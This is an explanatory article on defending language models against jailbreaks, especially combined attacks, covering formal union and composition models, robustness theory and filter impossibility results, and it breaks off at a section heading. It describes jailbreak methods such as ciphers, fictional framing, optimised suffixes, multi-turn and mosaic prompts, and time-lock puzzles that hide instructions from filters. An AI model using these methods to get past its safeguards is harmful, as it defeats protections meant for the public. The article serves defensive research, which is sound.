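# Defending language models against combined jailbreak attacks

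## Attack types, and three ways to face more than one

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude first learn to continue text from an enormous body of writing, and at that stage nothing in particular keeps them from explaining how to write malware. Developers then add safety training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, a model does much of the comparing, guided by a written list of principles. Both methods train the model to refuse most harmful requests that users state plainly. Jailbreaks make such requests less plainly, for example by writing them in cipher, placing them inside a story, or spreading them over a conversation.

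A defence that stops requests written in cipher may not stop requests framed as a story, and an attacker can try both or combine them by writing the story in cipher. Researchers in image recognition encountered this problem first, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### Adversarial examples in images

An image classifier $C$ takes a picture $x$ and returns a label. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, define an adversarial example as a picture $x'$ that looks like $x$ to a person and yet gets a different label, so that $C(x') \neq C(x)$. "Looks like" is hard to make exact. Most work replaces it with a limit on how far the pixels move:

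$$\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The norm on the left combines all the pixel changes into one number. With $p=\infty$, that number is the largest change to any pixel, so the attacker can change every pixel a little. The changes add up when $p=1$, and the attacker does better to change a few pixels a lot.

This yardstick doesn't work for rotations, because turning a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels, often by a lot, yet a person hardly notices. Engstrom and colleagues let an attacker rotate pictures by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to 3 pixels, and searched a grid of such changes for any that fooled the classifier. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small pictures, accuracy was 92.62% on the untouched images. It fell to 66.17% when the attacker could only shift, to 24.71% when the attacker could only rotate, and to 2.80% when the attacker could do both. Those classifiers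 are old, but newer models can have the same weakness. *Lost in Translation* (2024) includes tests of DINOv2, a large modern vision model, whose output stayed the same under the worst one-pixel shift on fewer than 63% of images.

The usual remedy is adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs with the correct answers attached. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, write the quantity that the training should make small as

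$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{r\in S} L\big(f(x_i+r),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y_i$ is the right label for picture $x_i$, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. $S$ is the perturbation set, the changes open to the attacker. Training alternates between finding a bad $r$ for the current classifier and adjusting the classifier to handle it. The worst $r$ is usually too hard to find, so an attack algorithm approximates the maximum. Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random rotations and shifts per picture and trained on the most damaging, which raised accuracy from 2.80% to 69.17%. A classifier trained against bounded pixel noise instead reached only 6.02% on the same test, so its training hardly helped against changes it hadn't covered.

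### From pixels to prompts

The same scheme carries over to text with some strain. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a jailbreak as a transformation that turns a harmful request into a new prompt. Write $x$ for the request, $t$ for the transformation and $M$ for the model, so that the answer is $M(t(x))$. A judge $J$, which may be a person but is usually another model, returns 1 if the answer gives the attacker what $x$ asked for and 0 if not. The attack success rate over $n$ requests is then

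$$\mathrm{ASR}(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J\big(M(t(x_i)),\,x_i\big)$$

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) counts "no change", $t(x)=x$, as a transformation. The argument below about unions and compositions depends on this.

The norm does not carry over to language models. A jailbreak has to preserve what the attacker wants, and a prompt can do that without sharing a word with the original. The defender therefore has no $\varepsilon$ to fix in advance, and the perturbation set is whatever transformations the defender thought to list.

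The judge is a weak point too. Xu and colleagues show it the original request and withhold the rewritten one, since the rewriting may disguise the attacker's aim. This seems sensible, but it may cause the judge to miss harmful answers. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *SoK*, had the same judge mark saved answers to one attack twice, once beside the original request and once beside the attack prompt. The success rate differed by 71 to 87 percentage points. Beside the original request, the judge did not flag many answers that their main judge, which saw only the answer, had marked harmful. Beside the attack prompt, it may have marked answers harmful because of the attacker's wording. Judging is unlikely to be easier when a combined attack rewrites the request twice.

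Published attack success rates now range from near 0% to 100%. In November 2026 entries in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting past the chemical weapons safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of getting past those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The research organisation FAR.AI reported success rates of 98–100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test* (2026). In July, FAR.AI priced attacks on four models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be broken for less than $300, whereas those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the testing. It would be a mistake to combine these results into a single ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable things,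 which depends on the requests, the criteria for success and the number of tries. A model can also reach 0% by refusing every request, which is why the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones.

### Kinds of jailbreak

In an encoding attack, the attacker alters characters, uses a cipher, switches language or writes the request as program code, relying on the model to understand a form that a filter misses or that safety training did not cover. Rewording keeps the text legible but replaces the words that would reveal a harmful request with synonyms, euphemisms or code words.

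Framing and role-play attacks may leave the request almost intact but change its context, presenting it as a scene in a novel, an academic exercise, or a task for a character the model is told to play.

An optimised suffix is a string, often gibberish, that an algorithm finds by testing which additions to the prompt make the model more likely to comply. The strongest versions use the model's gradients, which show how each change would affect the output. They therefore need access to the model's weights, though a string found on one model sometimes works on another. Many-example attacks fill the prompt with demonstrations of an assistant complying, and exploit the model's tendency to continue a pattern. Multi-turn attacks spread a harmful request across messages that each look harmless, so checking each message separately can miss them.

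Other researchers classify attacks differently. Xu and colleagues sort them into seven types by dominant mechanism. One type covers attacks in which a second language model writes and refines the prompts. This describes how the attacker finds a prompt rather than what the prompt does to the request, and the same search may produce either a role-play or a rewording. Hong and colleagues give each attack every label that fits. DRA, an attack that splits a request up and disguises it, gets three. Some named attacks are therefore already combinations, and the number of types a defender faces depends partly on the classification used.

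### One type, a union, a composition

Let $T_1$ be the set of transformations in one attack type, such as every encoding on the defender's list, and let $N_1(x)=\{t(x): t\in T_1\}$ be the set of prompts they can produce from the request $x$. Define $T_2$ and $N_2(x)$ the same way for framing. Defenders may use "multiple attacks" to mean any of three threats.

Against one attack type, the attacker picks a prompt from $N_1(x)$ and the defender knows that it will come from there.

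In a union attack, the attacker picks from $N_1(x)\cup N_2(x)$. The attacker can encode or frame each request, whichever works better, but cannot do both. The defender has to be ready for either without knowing which. Having a good defence against each may not be enough. Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of change, may be robust to neither.

Against a composition, the attacker applies one transformation to the output of another and sends $t_2(t_1(x))$. The prompts within reach are

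$$N_{12}(x)=\{\,t_2(t_1(x)) : t_1\in T_1,\ t_2\in T_2\,\}$$

Now suppose that both $T_1$ and $T_2$ contain "no change". An attacker who encodes and then changes nothing has produced $t_1(x)$, an ordinary encoded prompt. One who changes nothing and then frames has produced $t_2(x)$. Every prompt in the union is therefore also in the composed set:

$$N_1(x)\cup N_2(x)\subseteq N_{12}(x)$$

Write $A(N)$ for the share of requests on which at least one prompt in $N(x)$ succeeds. A larger set can only add successes, so

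$$A(N_{12})\ \ge\ A(N_1\cup N_2)\ \ge\ \max\{A(N_1),A(N_2)\}$$

An attacker who can compose attacks is at least as strong as one who must choose a single attack. A model that withstands every composition therefore also withstands the union, but the converse does not always hold.

The rotation experiment fits this pattern, because the grid for both changes together included a shift of zero and a rotation of zero. The 2.80% is accuracy against composition, so accuracy against the union must lie between that and the 24.71% for rotation alone. The four accuracy figures do not narrow the range further. If shifts and rotations caused errors on largely different pictures, the union could account for nearly all of the damage, so a steep fall in accuracy under a combined attack does not by itself show that combining the changes caused it.

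An attacker can also compose two kinds of change without applying both at full strength. Tramèr and Boneh study an attacker who splits a shared budget, using a fraction $\beta$ on one kind of change and $1-\beta$ on the other. Setting $\beta$ to 1 or 0 gives the single attacks, so this set also contains the union. Their theorems show that whether the mixtures in between add anything depends on the pair of attack types.

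The inequality is limited in practice because it compares what attackers can reach without accounting for how long they need to find it. With only three tries, an attacker choosing at random may well do worse with the larger set than with the smaller one.

### Why a given combination can be weaker than its parts

The inequality applies to an attacker who may stop after one transformation, so it does not show that two transformations beat one. An attacker who always applies the same two can do worse than with one, because the second can make the first less effective.

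Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Compositional Jailbreaking*. They took twelve simple transformations, each carried out by a language model instructed to rewrite the prompt, and fed the output of one into the next. They applied these to 520 harmful requests and tried the resulting prompts on three older models: DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. When the first transformation scrambled characters, most pairs produced no prompts in which both changes were still recognisable, because the second rewriter needed readable text.

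Fictional framing, their best single transformation, succeeded on 63.1%, 69.9% and 46.6% of requests on the three models, while most of the others stayed below 20%. Putting a weaker transformation before the fictional framing often worked better than the weaker one alone, but consistently worse than fictional framing alone.

A combination can also stay intact but disguise the request so heavily that the model can't understand it. Hong and colleagues counted cases in which a model answered a plain harmful request but gave no harmful answer once an attack had rewritten it. This happened 20.3% of the time on five open models they ran themselves and 4.2% of the time on six models they reached through hosted interfaces. Part of the gap arises because the hosted models answered only 10.3% of the plain requests, compared with 36.0% for the open models, and so had fewer harmful answers to lose. Ministral-8B's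 rate of harmful answers fell from 55.2% on plain requests to an average of 24.8% under sixteen attacks. Some of the saved answers showed that a model had clearly failed to parse the disguised text.

Protection of that sort may not last, because a more capable model can read more disguised requests. In the same tests, CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request, was the most successful attack against GPT-4.1 (94%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (68%), but not against any of the five open models. Capability alone does not determine the outcome, however, since most fixed transformations had success rates near zero against GPT-5.2.

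### Order, and the number of combinations

Order matters, even for images, because each step works on the output of the previous one. Applying a rotation $R$ to a point $v$ and then shifting it by $d$ gives $Rv+d$. Shifting first gives $R(v+d)=Rv+Rd$, which is a different point unless one of the changes is zero. This difference is mild because a different shift would correct it, but with text there may be no way to correct it. If someone rewords a request and then enciphers it, the result carries both changes, but enciphering first leaves little to reword. Bugnot and colleagues name encryption followed by paraphrasing as a pair that fails to keep both changes. Fiction also did worse as the first step than as the second.

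Each order therefore needs its own test. Twelve transformations, used without repetition, give $12\times 11=132$ ordered pairs and $12\times 11\times 10=1{,}320$ ordered triples. Twenty give 380 pairs and 6,840 triples, so a tester who stops at pairs has tried one in nineteen of these sequences. Bugnot and colleagues tested all 132 pairs on 520 requests, which comes to 68,640 prompts per model, and stopped at two steps because of the cost. Testing all triples of twenty transformations on as many requests would take about 3.6 million prompts per model. Even that allows only one prompt per sequence for each request, although a language model seldom rewords a request the same way twice.

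## What theory says about resisting several attacks at once

Nobody can test every sequence of transformations, so it would help a defender to know beforehand whether a single model can resist several attack types at all. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, on simple artificial data, no classifier can resist certain pairs of attacks together.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

In their model every input has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ numerical features:

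$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1),\quad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

The strong feature $x_0$ matches the label with probability $p_0$. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is a small distance $\eta$ from zero, on the label's side. One weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but a classifier that adds up all $d$ of them does far better because the noise largely cancels.

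Suppose $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.02$ (so $\alpha=2$), and $x_0$ is correct 95% of the time. A single weak feature has the correct sign 50.8% of the time. The sum of the weak features has a mean 200 away from zero on the correct side and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct 97.7% of the time.

Tramèr and Boneh measure failure by risk, the probability that an attacker can cause an error:

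$$R(f;S)=\Pr\big[\,f(x+r)\neq y \ \text{ for some } r\in S\,\big]$$

With two perturbation sets, the average risk is the mean of the risks from each set, and the worst-case risk is the risk from the union of the sets. The worst-case risk is never lower than the average risk, so any lower bound on the average risk is also a lower bound on the worst-case risk.

### Why resisting one attack can mean failing against another

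Consider one attacker whose noise has an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $2\eta$, which caps the change to each feature, and another with an $\ell_1$ limit of 2, which caps the total change. Theorem 1 of Tramèr and Boneh is that every classifier $f$ has

$$\tfrac12\big[R(f;S_\infty)+R(f;S_1)\big]\ \ge\ \tfrac12$$

A classifier that ignores its input and always answers $+1$ already achieves ½. Tramèr and Boneh call two such perturbation types mutually exclusive.

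In the example, $2\eta$ is 0.04. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can lower $x_0$ from 1 to 0.96, which leaves its sign alone. The same 0.04 on each of 10,000 weak features moves their sum by 400, from 200 on the correct side of zero to 200 on the wrong side. The $\ell_1$ attacker can use the whole allowance to turn $x_0$ from 1 to $-1$, but can move the sum of the weak features by only 2, which is negligible next to 200. Each attack spares the feature that the other destroys. Working out the accuracies for three classifiers gives:

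| Classifier uses | Untouched inputs | $\ell_\infty$ noise | $\ell_1$ noise | Mean of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature only | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Sum of the weak features only | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |
| Both, weighted to do best on untouched inputs | 99.2% | 9.8% | 89.5% | 49.7% |

Using all the features gives the highest accuracy on untouched inputs, yet its mean under attack is no better than a coin toss.

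The proof compares two attacked inputs. When the $\ell_\infty$ attacker shifts the weak features of an input with label $+1$, $x_0$ still usually points to $+1$, but the weak features, as a group, point to $-1$. When the $\ell_1$ attacker flips the strong feature of an input with label $-1$, the result is the same pattern. The two attacked inputs have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels, so a classifier's accuracies against these two attacks add up to exactly 1. Stronger attacks within the same limits can only lower the total. This holds for every classifier, regardless of its size or the amount of training data.

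The result also depends heavily on how the data are built. Tramèr and Boneh warn that distributions like this one are much simpler than real data, and that such proofs do not necessarily mean that real models must fail. They hypothesize that current models rely on superficial statistics that partly resemble the weak features. Real attacks also leave traces that the artificial ones do not, such as the black corners that may appear when a photograph is rotated. Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, used such differences to sort attacked images by type first, and gained more than 5% over earlier adversarial training on a union of three kinds of noise. Sorting could not help in the setting of Theorem 1, because the two attacked inputs look alike.

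Theorem 2 concerns noise and rotation. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features on a grid, like pixels, and let $x_0$ vary a little around $y$ instead of being exactly $+1$ or $-1$. The weak features are interchangeable, so the only thing that a small rotation or shift accomplishes is to move $x_0$ to one of $N$ positions. For every classifier, the average risk against $\ell_\infty$ noise and rotation is then at least

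$$\tfrac12-O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

which approaches a coin toss as $N$ grows. Among many noisy values there is nearly always one that could pass for a strong feature of the opposite label. The attacker swaps it into the place of $x_0$, and the real $x_0$ is then hard to spot among the others. A classifier can avoid the trap by ignoring all $N$ positions, but then it relies on weak features alone, which $\ell_\infty$ noise can reverse.

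For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, $N=49$. With $\alpha=2$ and at least 200 weak features, one classifier errs less than 10% of the time under noise, and a different one does so under rotation. No single classifier can bring its average risk below about 42.5%, a figure Tramèr and Boneh estimated by simulation.

### Mixing two attacks on one budget

An attacker who can split a shared budget between two kinds of change sometimes gains nothing over one who must choose a single kind. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results to get a score, and answers with the score's sign. Suppose one kind of noise can lower the score by at most 6 and another by at most 4. Spending half the budget on each lowers it by at most $3+2=5$, and no split can beat 6. More generally, for a linear classifier and two norm-bounded attacks, the risk from any mixture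 equals the risk from the union (Claim 3).

The claim holds for any distribution of data, and it extends to networks that behave linearly close to each input. The same geometry can also help the defender. The mixtures fill in the space between two sets of perturbations, so resisting both sets means resisting whatever lies between them. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) uses this to derive guarantees for every intermediate norm from the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms alone. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (2021) gives an example for CIFAR10 images. An affine classifier (one that is linear apart from a constant) that resists $\ell_1$ perturbations up to 12 and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations up to 8/255 also resists $\ell_2$ perturbations, which are measured by straight-line distance, up to about 0.62. The usual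 $\ell_2$ target is 0.5.

Linearity matters, though, as a second version of Tramèr and Boneh's example shows. With noise limits of $3/\sqrt d$ and 3, a non-linear classifier can keep its risk from the union at or below 35%, but every classifier has a risk of at least 50% against mixtures. A mixed attack can move the centre of every weak feature to zero with two thirds of the $\ell_\infty$ limit and set $x_0$ to zero with the remaining third of the $\ell_1$ limit, which leaves the input with no information about its label. Erasing a feature takes half as much noise as reversing it, so an attacker without enough noise to reverse both kinds of feature may still be able to erase both.

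Rotation can break the equality even for linear classifiers. Theorem 4 covers a linear classifier in the rotation model whose weight on $x_0$ is larger than its weights on the other features, all of them positive. Mixing rotation with $\ell_\infty$ noise then gives a strictly higher risk than the union. The reason is that rotation doesn't do damage in proportion to its budget. In the proof, Tramèr and Boneh construct an input with a score of 1.1, measured in units of the most that full-strength noise can remove. Noise alone leaves 0.1, and so does the best rotation alone, so the answer stays correct. But the most damaging rotation only swaps $x_0$ with its neighbour, which uses $2/N$ of the budget, or 4% when $N=49$. The other 96% can go on noise:

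$$1.1-1-0.96=-0.86$$

The sign flips. The theorem guarantees that such inputs exist but doesn't establish how common they are, a question left to the experiments on images.

A shared budget probably does not describe jailbreaks. An attacker who writes a harmful request in cipher does not have to shorten the story around it. If the two attackers in the first linear example could both act at full strength, the score would fall by 10 instead of 6. Unless one transformation interferes with the other, combining attacks on text is closer to adding their damage than averaging it, so defenders can take little reassurance from Claim 3.

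### When only harmful inputs come under attack

Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker push positive inputs towards negative and negative inputs towards positive. Their proof of Theorem 1 needs both, because it pairs an attacked input of one label with an attacked input of the other. But a jailbreak attacker has no reason to make a harmless request look harmful, and a model in doubt can always refuse.

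Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) formalised this kind of problem for spam, malware and similar cases in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*. They designate one class as sensitive and require only that small changes never move an input out of it. Their classifier computes a score and compares it with a threshold. Moving the threshold to make the sensitive class harder to escape causes more errors on the other class. At the extreme, the classifier assigns everything to the sensitive class, which stops every attack but also blocks every harmless input.

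The example with 10,000 weak features shows how much the lopsidedness can help. The calculation extends Tramèr and Boneh's model and is not a published theorem. Let $+1$ mean harmful and $-1$ harmless. A filter checks two cues, the sign of $x_0$ and the sign of the sum of the weak features, and refuses if either looks harmful. It answers an untouched harmless request only if both cues are correct, which happens with probability $0.95\times0.977\approx0.928$, so it refuses about 7% of these requests.

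Now suppose an attacker may use either kind of noise on each harmful request, but not both. The $\ell_\infty$ noise usually reverses the weak cue and leaves $x_0$ in place, so it works only where $x_0$ was already wrong, which is $0.05\times0.977\approx4.9\%$ of requests. The $\ell_1$ noise reverses $x_0$ and works only where the weak cue was already wrong, which adds 2.2%. In total, the attacker succeeds about 7% of the time.

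Theorem 1 does not rule out this result, because a harmful input changed by one attack no longer matches any attacked harmless input. When the cues disagree, either someone has tampered with a harmful request or one of the cues has failed by chance, which happens on about 7% of untouched requests. It is acceptable for the filter to refuse every request on which the cues disagree.

An attacker who uses both kinds of noise at full strength succeeds about 98% of the time. A cleverer rule on the same features wouldn't rescue the filter. Reversing $x_0$ and shifting every weak feature by 0.04 gives harmful requests exactly the distribution of untouched harmless ones, so any filter has to treat the two groups alike. If it refuses a share $q$ of harmless requests, then

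$$\text{success rate of the composed attack}\ \ge\ 1-q$$

Stopping half of these attacks would mean refusing at least half of all harmless requests. A more cautious threshold helps mainly against an attacker limited to one attack type per request. If the filter refuses whenever the weak features sum to more than $-100$, instead of more than 0, it refuses 20% of harmless requests. That attacker's success rate falls from 7% to 4%, while the rate for an attacker who combines types falls from 98% to 84%. An attacker who must split a single budget across types gets past the original filter about 52% of the time.

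These figures depend on each attack damaging one cue and leaving the other intact. A single attack that damaged both would do as well as the composition. The rule also refuses more harmless requests as the list of attack types grows. If each of ten independent cues wrongly flagged 5% of harmless requests, the filter would refuse about 40% of them.

Work on detectors gives another reason not to assume that refusal makes defense easy. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) compares classifiers that must label every input with detectors that may reject suspicious ones. One can turn a detector that resists changes up to distance $\varepsilon$ into a classifier that resists changes up to $\varepsilon/2$. Given an input that an attacker has moved by up to $\varepsilon/2$, the classifier searches everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for an input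 that the detector accepts, and copies that input's label. The search finds something because the original input, which the detector accepts, is in that range. The copied label is correct because everything in the range is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, where the detector accepts nothing under a wrong label.

The search is far too slow to run, but it needs no additional training data. A detector that seems to work very well therefore implies that a classifier can learn robustness from surprisingly little data, which gives researchers a way to check such results. Tramèr re-examined 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

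The same search works when only harmful inputs are attacked. It labels an input harmless if the filter passes any nearby input, and harmful otherwise. Being able to refuse therefore reduces the data needed by at most as much as halving the attack distance would. But the argument requires a distance that adds up from step to step, and prompts have no such distance; there is no known way to define half an encoding, for example.

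### Limits on filters for language models

Most of the theory written for language models starts from text and concerns what a filter could catch in principle. Several of the results are impossibility theorems, and how much they rule out depends on their assumptions.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a defence that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. They assume that a numerical score measures how unsafe the result of a prompt is, and that prompts form a connected space in which one can pass gradually from a safe prompt to an unsafe one. If the rewriting is continuous, so that similar prompts yield similar rewrites, and leaves every safe prompt unchanged, it can't make every result safe. This is because a path of safe prompts can lead up to the edge of the safe region. The defence changes none of the prompts on that path, so by continuity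 it also leaves the prompt at the edge unchanged, and that prompt's score is exactly at the safety threshold.

A prompt exactly at the threshold is a small failure. To show that a whole region stays unsafe, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that the score rises faster on the way into the unsafe region than the rewriting can pull it down. They note that their theorems exclude, among other things, training, output filters and systems that may reject a prompt. The two-cue filter above is not continuous in their sense, because refusal is an abrupt change. They also have a version for finite sets of prompts, where a defence that makes every prompt safe must send some different prompts to the same rewrite and so lose information. That loss is intended in a filter that answers every harmful prompt with the same refusal.

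Other results do cover refusal, and rely on limits to what algorithms can decide. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) apply this to models that read and write code to show that no filter can reliably recognise every program that does something forbidden. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory and doesn't strictly apply to prompts and answers of limited length.

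Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) clarify how much this limit matters in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* by working out exactly when a perfect output filter exists, meaning one that blocks every forbidden text and passes everything else. They define a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts. If the model could produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on all programs that would ever perform a harmful action. A filter that catches every one of those programs must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

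If outputs have a maximum length, the set of forbidden texts is finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle as an enormous lookup table, although no general method can construct it from the length limit. The theorem also does not imply that filters must err often. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted. However, that guarantee holds on average over ordinary use, and attackers do not choose prompts the way ordinary users do. If a filter errs on only one text in a billion, an attacker who knows that text can still make it fail every time.

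Glukhov and colleagues' other theorem is closer to the problem of combined attacks, and a length limit does not defeat it. It concerns users who ask for the answer in a disguised form. The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The model can carry out whatever transformation the user describes.
- The user can undo it.
- The filter sees only the output and doesn't know the transformation.
- A text counts as forbidden whenever its recipient can turn it back into something forbidden.

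Suppose a policy permits some outputs and forbids others. Forbidden texts can be paired one-to-one with permitted ones. This pairing is a code, and a user who knows it can recover a forbidden text from a permitted one. Since the filter can't detect whether the user has such a code, it can't treat any of the permitted texts as safe, and the only policies left are to allow everything or to allow nothing.

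The result depends mainly on the fourth assumption, which also explains why the two theorems disagree about texts of limited length. Amer and colleagues treat a text as either on the forbidden list or not, while Glukhov and colleagues make its status depend on who receives it, so a recipe for soup is forbidden to a user who has a code that turns it into malware. This is a strange demand to make of a filter, because if the model really was asked for soup, the code contains all of the malware. In practice, an attacker has to choose a code before seeing the answer, and the code must be simple enough for the model to apply. Simple codes tend to produce text that looks encoded, which a filter can refuse, though this also affects people with honest reasons for encoding things.

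Glukhov and colleagues note that their theorem also does not cover filters that see the prompt along with the answer, or filters that read the model's internal representations. A filter that sees the prompt may find the instructions for the encoding there. But if those instructions amount to a program, working out their effect may require running them. Models in 2023 were often too unreliable to apply a complicated transformation, and Glukhov and colleagues expected that tools for running code would solve this. The first assumption is much easier to satisfy now that models routinely write and run programs.

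*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models no efficient prompt filter exists. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. An attacker can use one to hide a harmful instruction in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model runs long enough to recover the instruction, but a much faster filter does not, so it cannot distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones.

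Besides the cryptographic assumption, the result requires a filter substantially weaker than the model, and a model built specifically to solve the puzzle and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour is contrived, but they argue that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses turn into real attacks, and cite the theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts in 2016. They also prove a similar theorem for output filters, which holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. That theorem assumes that harmfulness is hard to compute, so it has little bearing on answers that an expert would immediately recognise as dangerous.

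The general point matters even if no deployed model solves time-lock puzzles. Developers want filters to use little compute, and such a filter can decode fewer disguises than the model it protects. Each disguise that the model can decode but the filter can't is an attack type that attackers can combine with any other transformation. The theorem doesn't show how large this gap is for real filters, which depends on how they are built and what information they receive.

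Even a filter that understands every text perfectly can miss harm that no single text contains. Glukhov and colleagues describe "mosaic prompts", in which an attacker asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) similarly proves that two AI agents may reach a forbidden capability by combining their abilities, even if neither can reach it alone.

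The mosaic attack requires the attacker to already know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Someone who knows that much may need little help from the model, while a novice may not get far. A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot distinguish between the two.

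## What image classifiers showed when trained against several attacks

The impossibility results for pairs of attacks concern artificial data built so that the attacks conflict. Real pictures may have features that survive both attacks, which researchers can check by training a classifier on several attacks and then testing it. These classifiers have lost anywhere from a few percentage points to almost all of their protection against one of the attacks, depending on which attacks researchers paired.

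### Average, worst case, or merged

Let $A_1,\dots,A_n$ be attack algorithms, one for each attack type, so that $A_k(x)$ is the version of picture $x$ that attack $k$ produces. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training on them. One uses every attacked version and minimises the average loss. The other uses only the version with the highest loss:

$$\text{average: }\ \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}L\big(f(A_k(x)),y\big)\qquad\quad \text{worst case: }\ \max_{k}\,L\big(f(A_k(x)),y\big)$$

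If one attack gives a picture a loss of 0.2 and another gives it a loss of 3.0, average training uses both versions, while worst-case training uses only the second until its loss falls below that of the first. Worst-case training therefore directly optimizes the risk from the union of attacks. Both methods run all $n$ attacks on every picture throughout training, so the compute they need grows in proportion to $n$.

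Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merge the attacks instead. The usual attacks on images take small steps, each using the gradient to move the pixels in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the result exceeds the limit, the attack pulls it back to the nearest allowed point. The best direction depends on the norm. An $\ell_\infty$ step moves every pixel by the same amount, while an $\ell_1$ step changes only one pixel or a few.

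Worst-case training runs one such attack per norm from start to finish and compares the results at the end. Maini and colleagues compare them after every step. From the current change $\delta^{(t)}$, they compute a candidate for each norm $p$,

$$\delta_p^{(t+1)}=P_p\big(\delta^{(t)}+v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big)$$

where $v_p$ is the step and $P_p$ pulls the result back within that norm's limit. They keep the candidate with the highest loss and continue from there. An attack can thus begin as $\ell_\infty$ noise and finish as $\ell_1$ noise, and may find damaging changes that the separate attacks miss. The final change still lies within a single norm's limit, so this trains against a union attack and not a composition.

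### The cost on CIFAR10

Tramèr and Boneh trained the same network in several ways and tested each version on 1,000 pictures. The figures below are the percentage of pictures each version still classified correctly.

| Trained on | Untouched | $\ell_\infty$ noise | $\ell_1$ noise | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
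| $\ell_1$ only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, average | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, worst case | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training on $\ell_\infty$ noise gave 71.0% accuracy against that noise but only 16.4% against the union of attacks. Training on $\ell_1$ noise alone gave 53.1% against the union. Worst-case training improved accuracy against the union by 45 points over $\ell_\infty$ training, but by only 8 points over $\ell_1$ training.

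Without any trade-off, one classifier could at best match both specialists, scoring 71.0% and 66.2% against their respective attacks. It would score 66.2% against the union if the pictures it failed on overlapped as much as possible. Worst-case training reached 61.1%. Failures on different pictures could explain part of that gap, but the classifier also scored 5.3 and 3.7 points below the specialists against the individual attacks, so the trade-off was real.

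It was also far milder than in the artificial example, where no classifier could do better than chance. The scores in the last row imply that the classifier withstood both attacks on 61% of the pictures, neither attack on 33%, and exactly one on about 6%. Tramèr and Boneh take this as a hint that some pictures are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

Both jointly trained classifiers had 100% accuracy on the training images, so the shortfall appeared only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they did not learn features that resist both attacks.

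Pairing $\ell_\infty$ noise with rotations and shifts gave similar results. A classifier trained on noise alone scored 8.7% against the union, and one trained on rotations alone scored 0.0%. Worst-case training raised the score to 65.7%, when the most that could be hoped for was 71.0%. A program that checked for the black corners left by rotation and passed each picture to the classifier trained on the matching attack would have averaged about 77% over the two attacks, compared with 73.0% for average training. Tramèr and Boneh take the network's failure to learn this simple rule as a possible sign of a limit to adversarial training itself.

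### A false sense of security on MNIST

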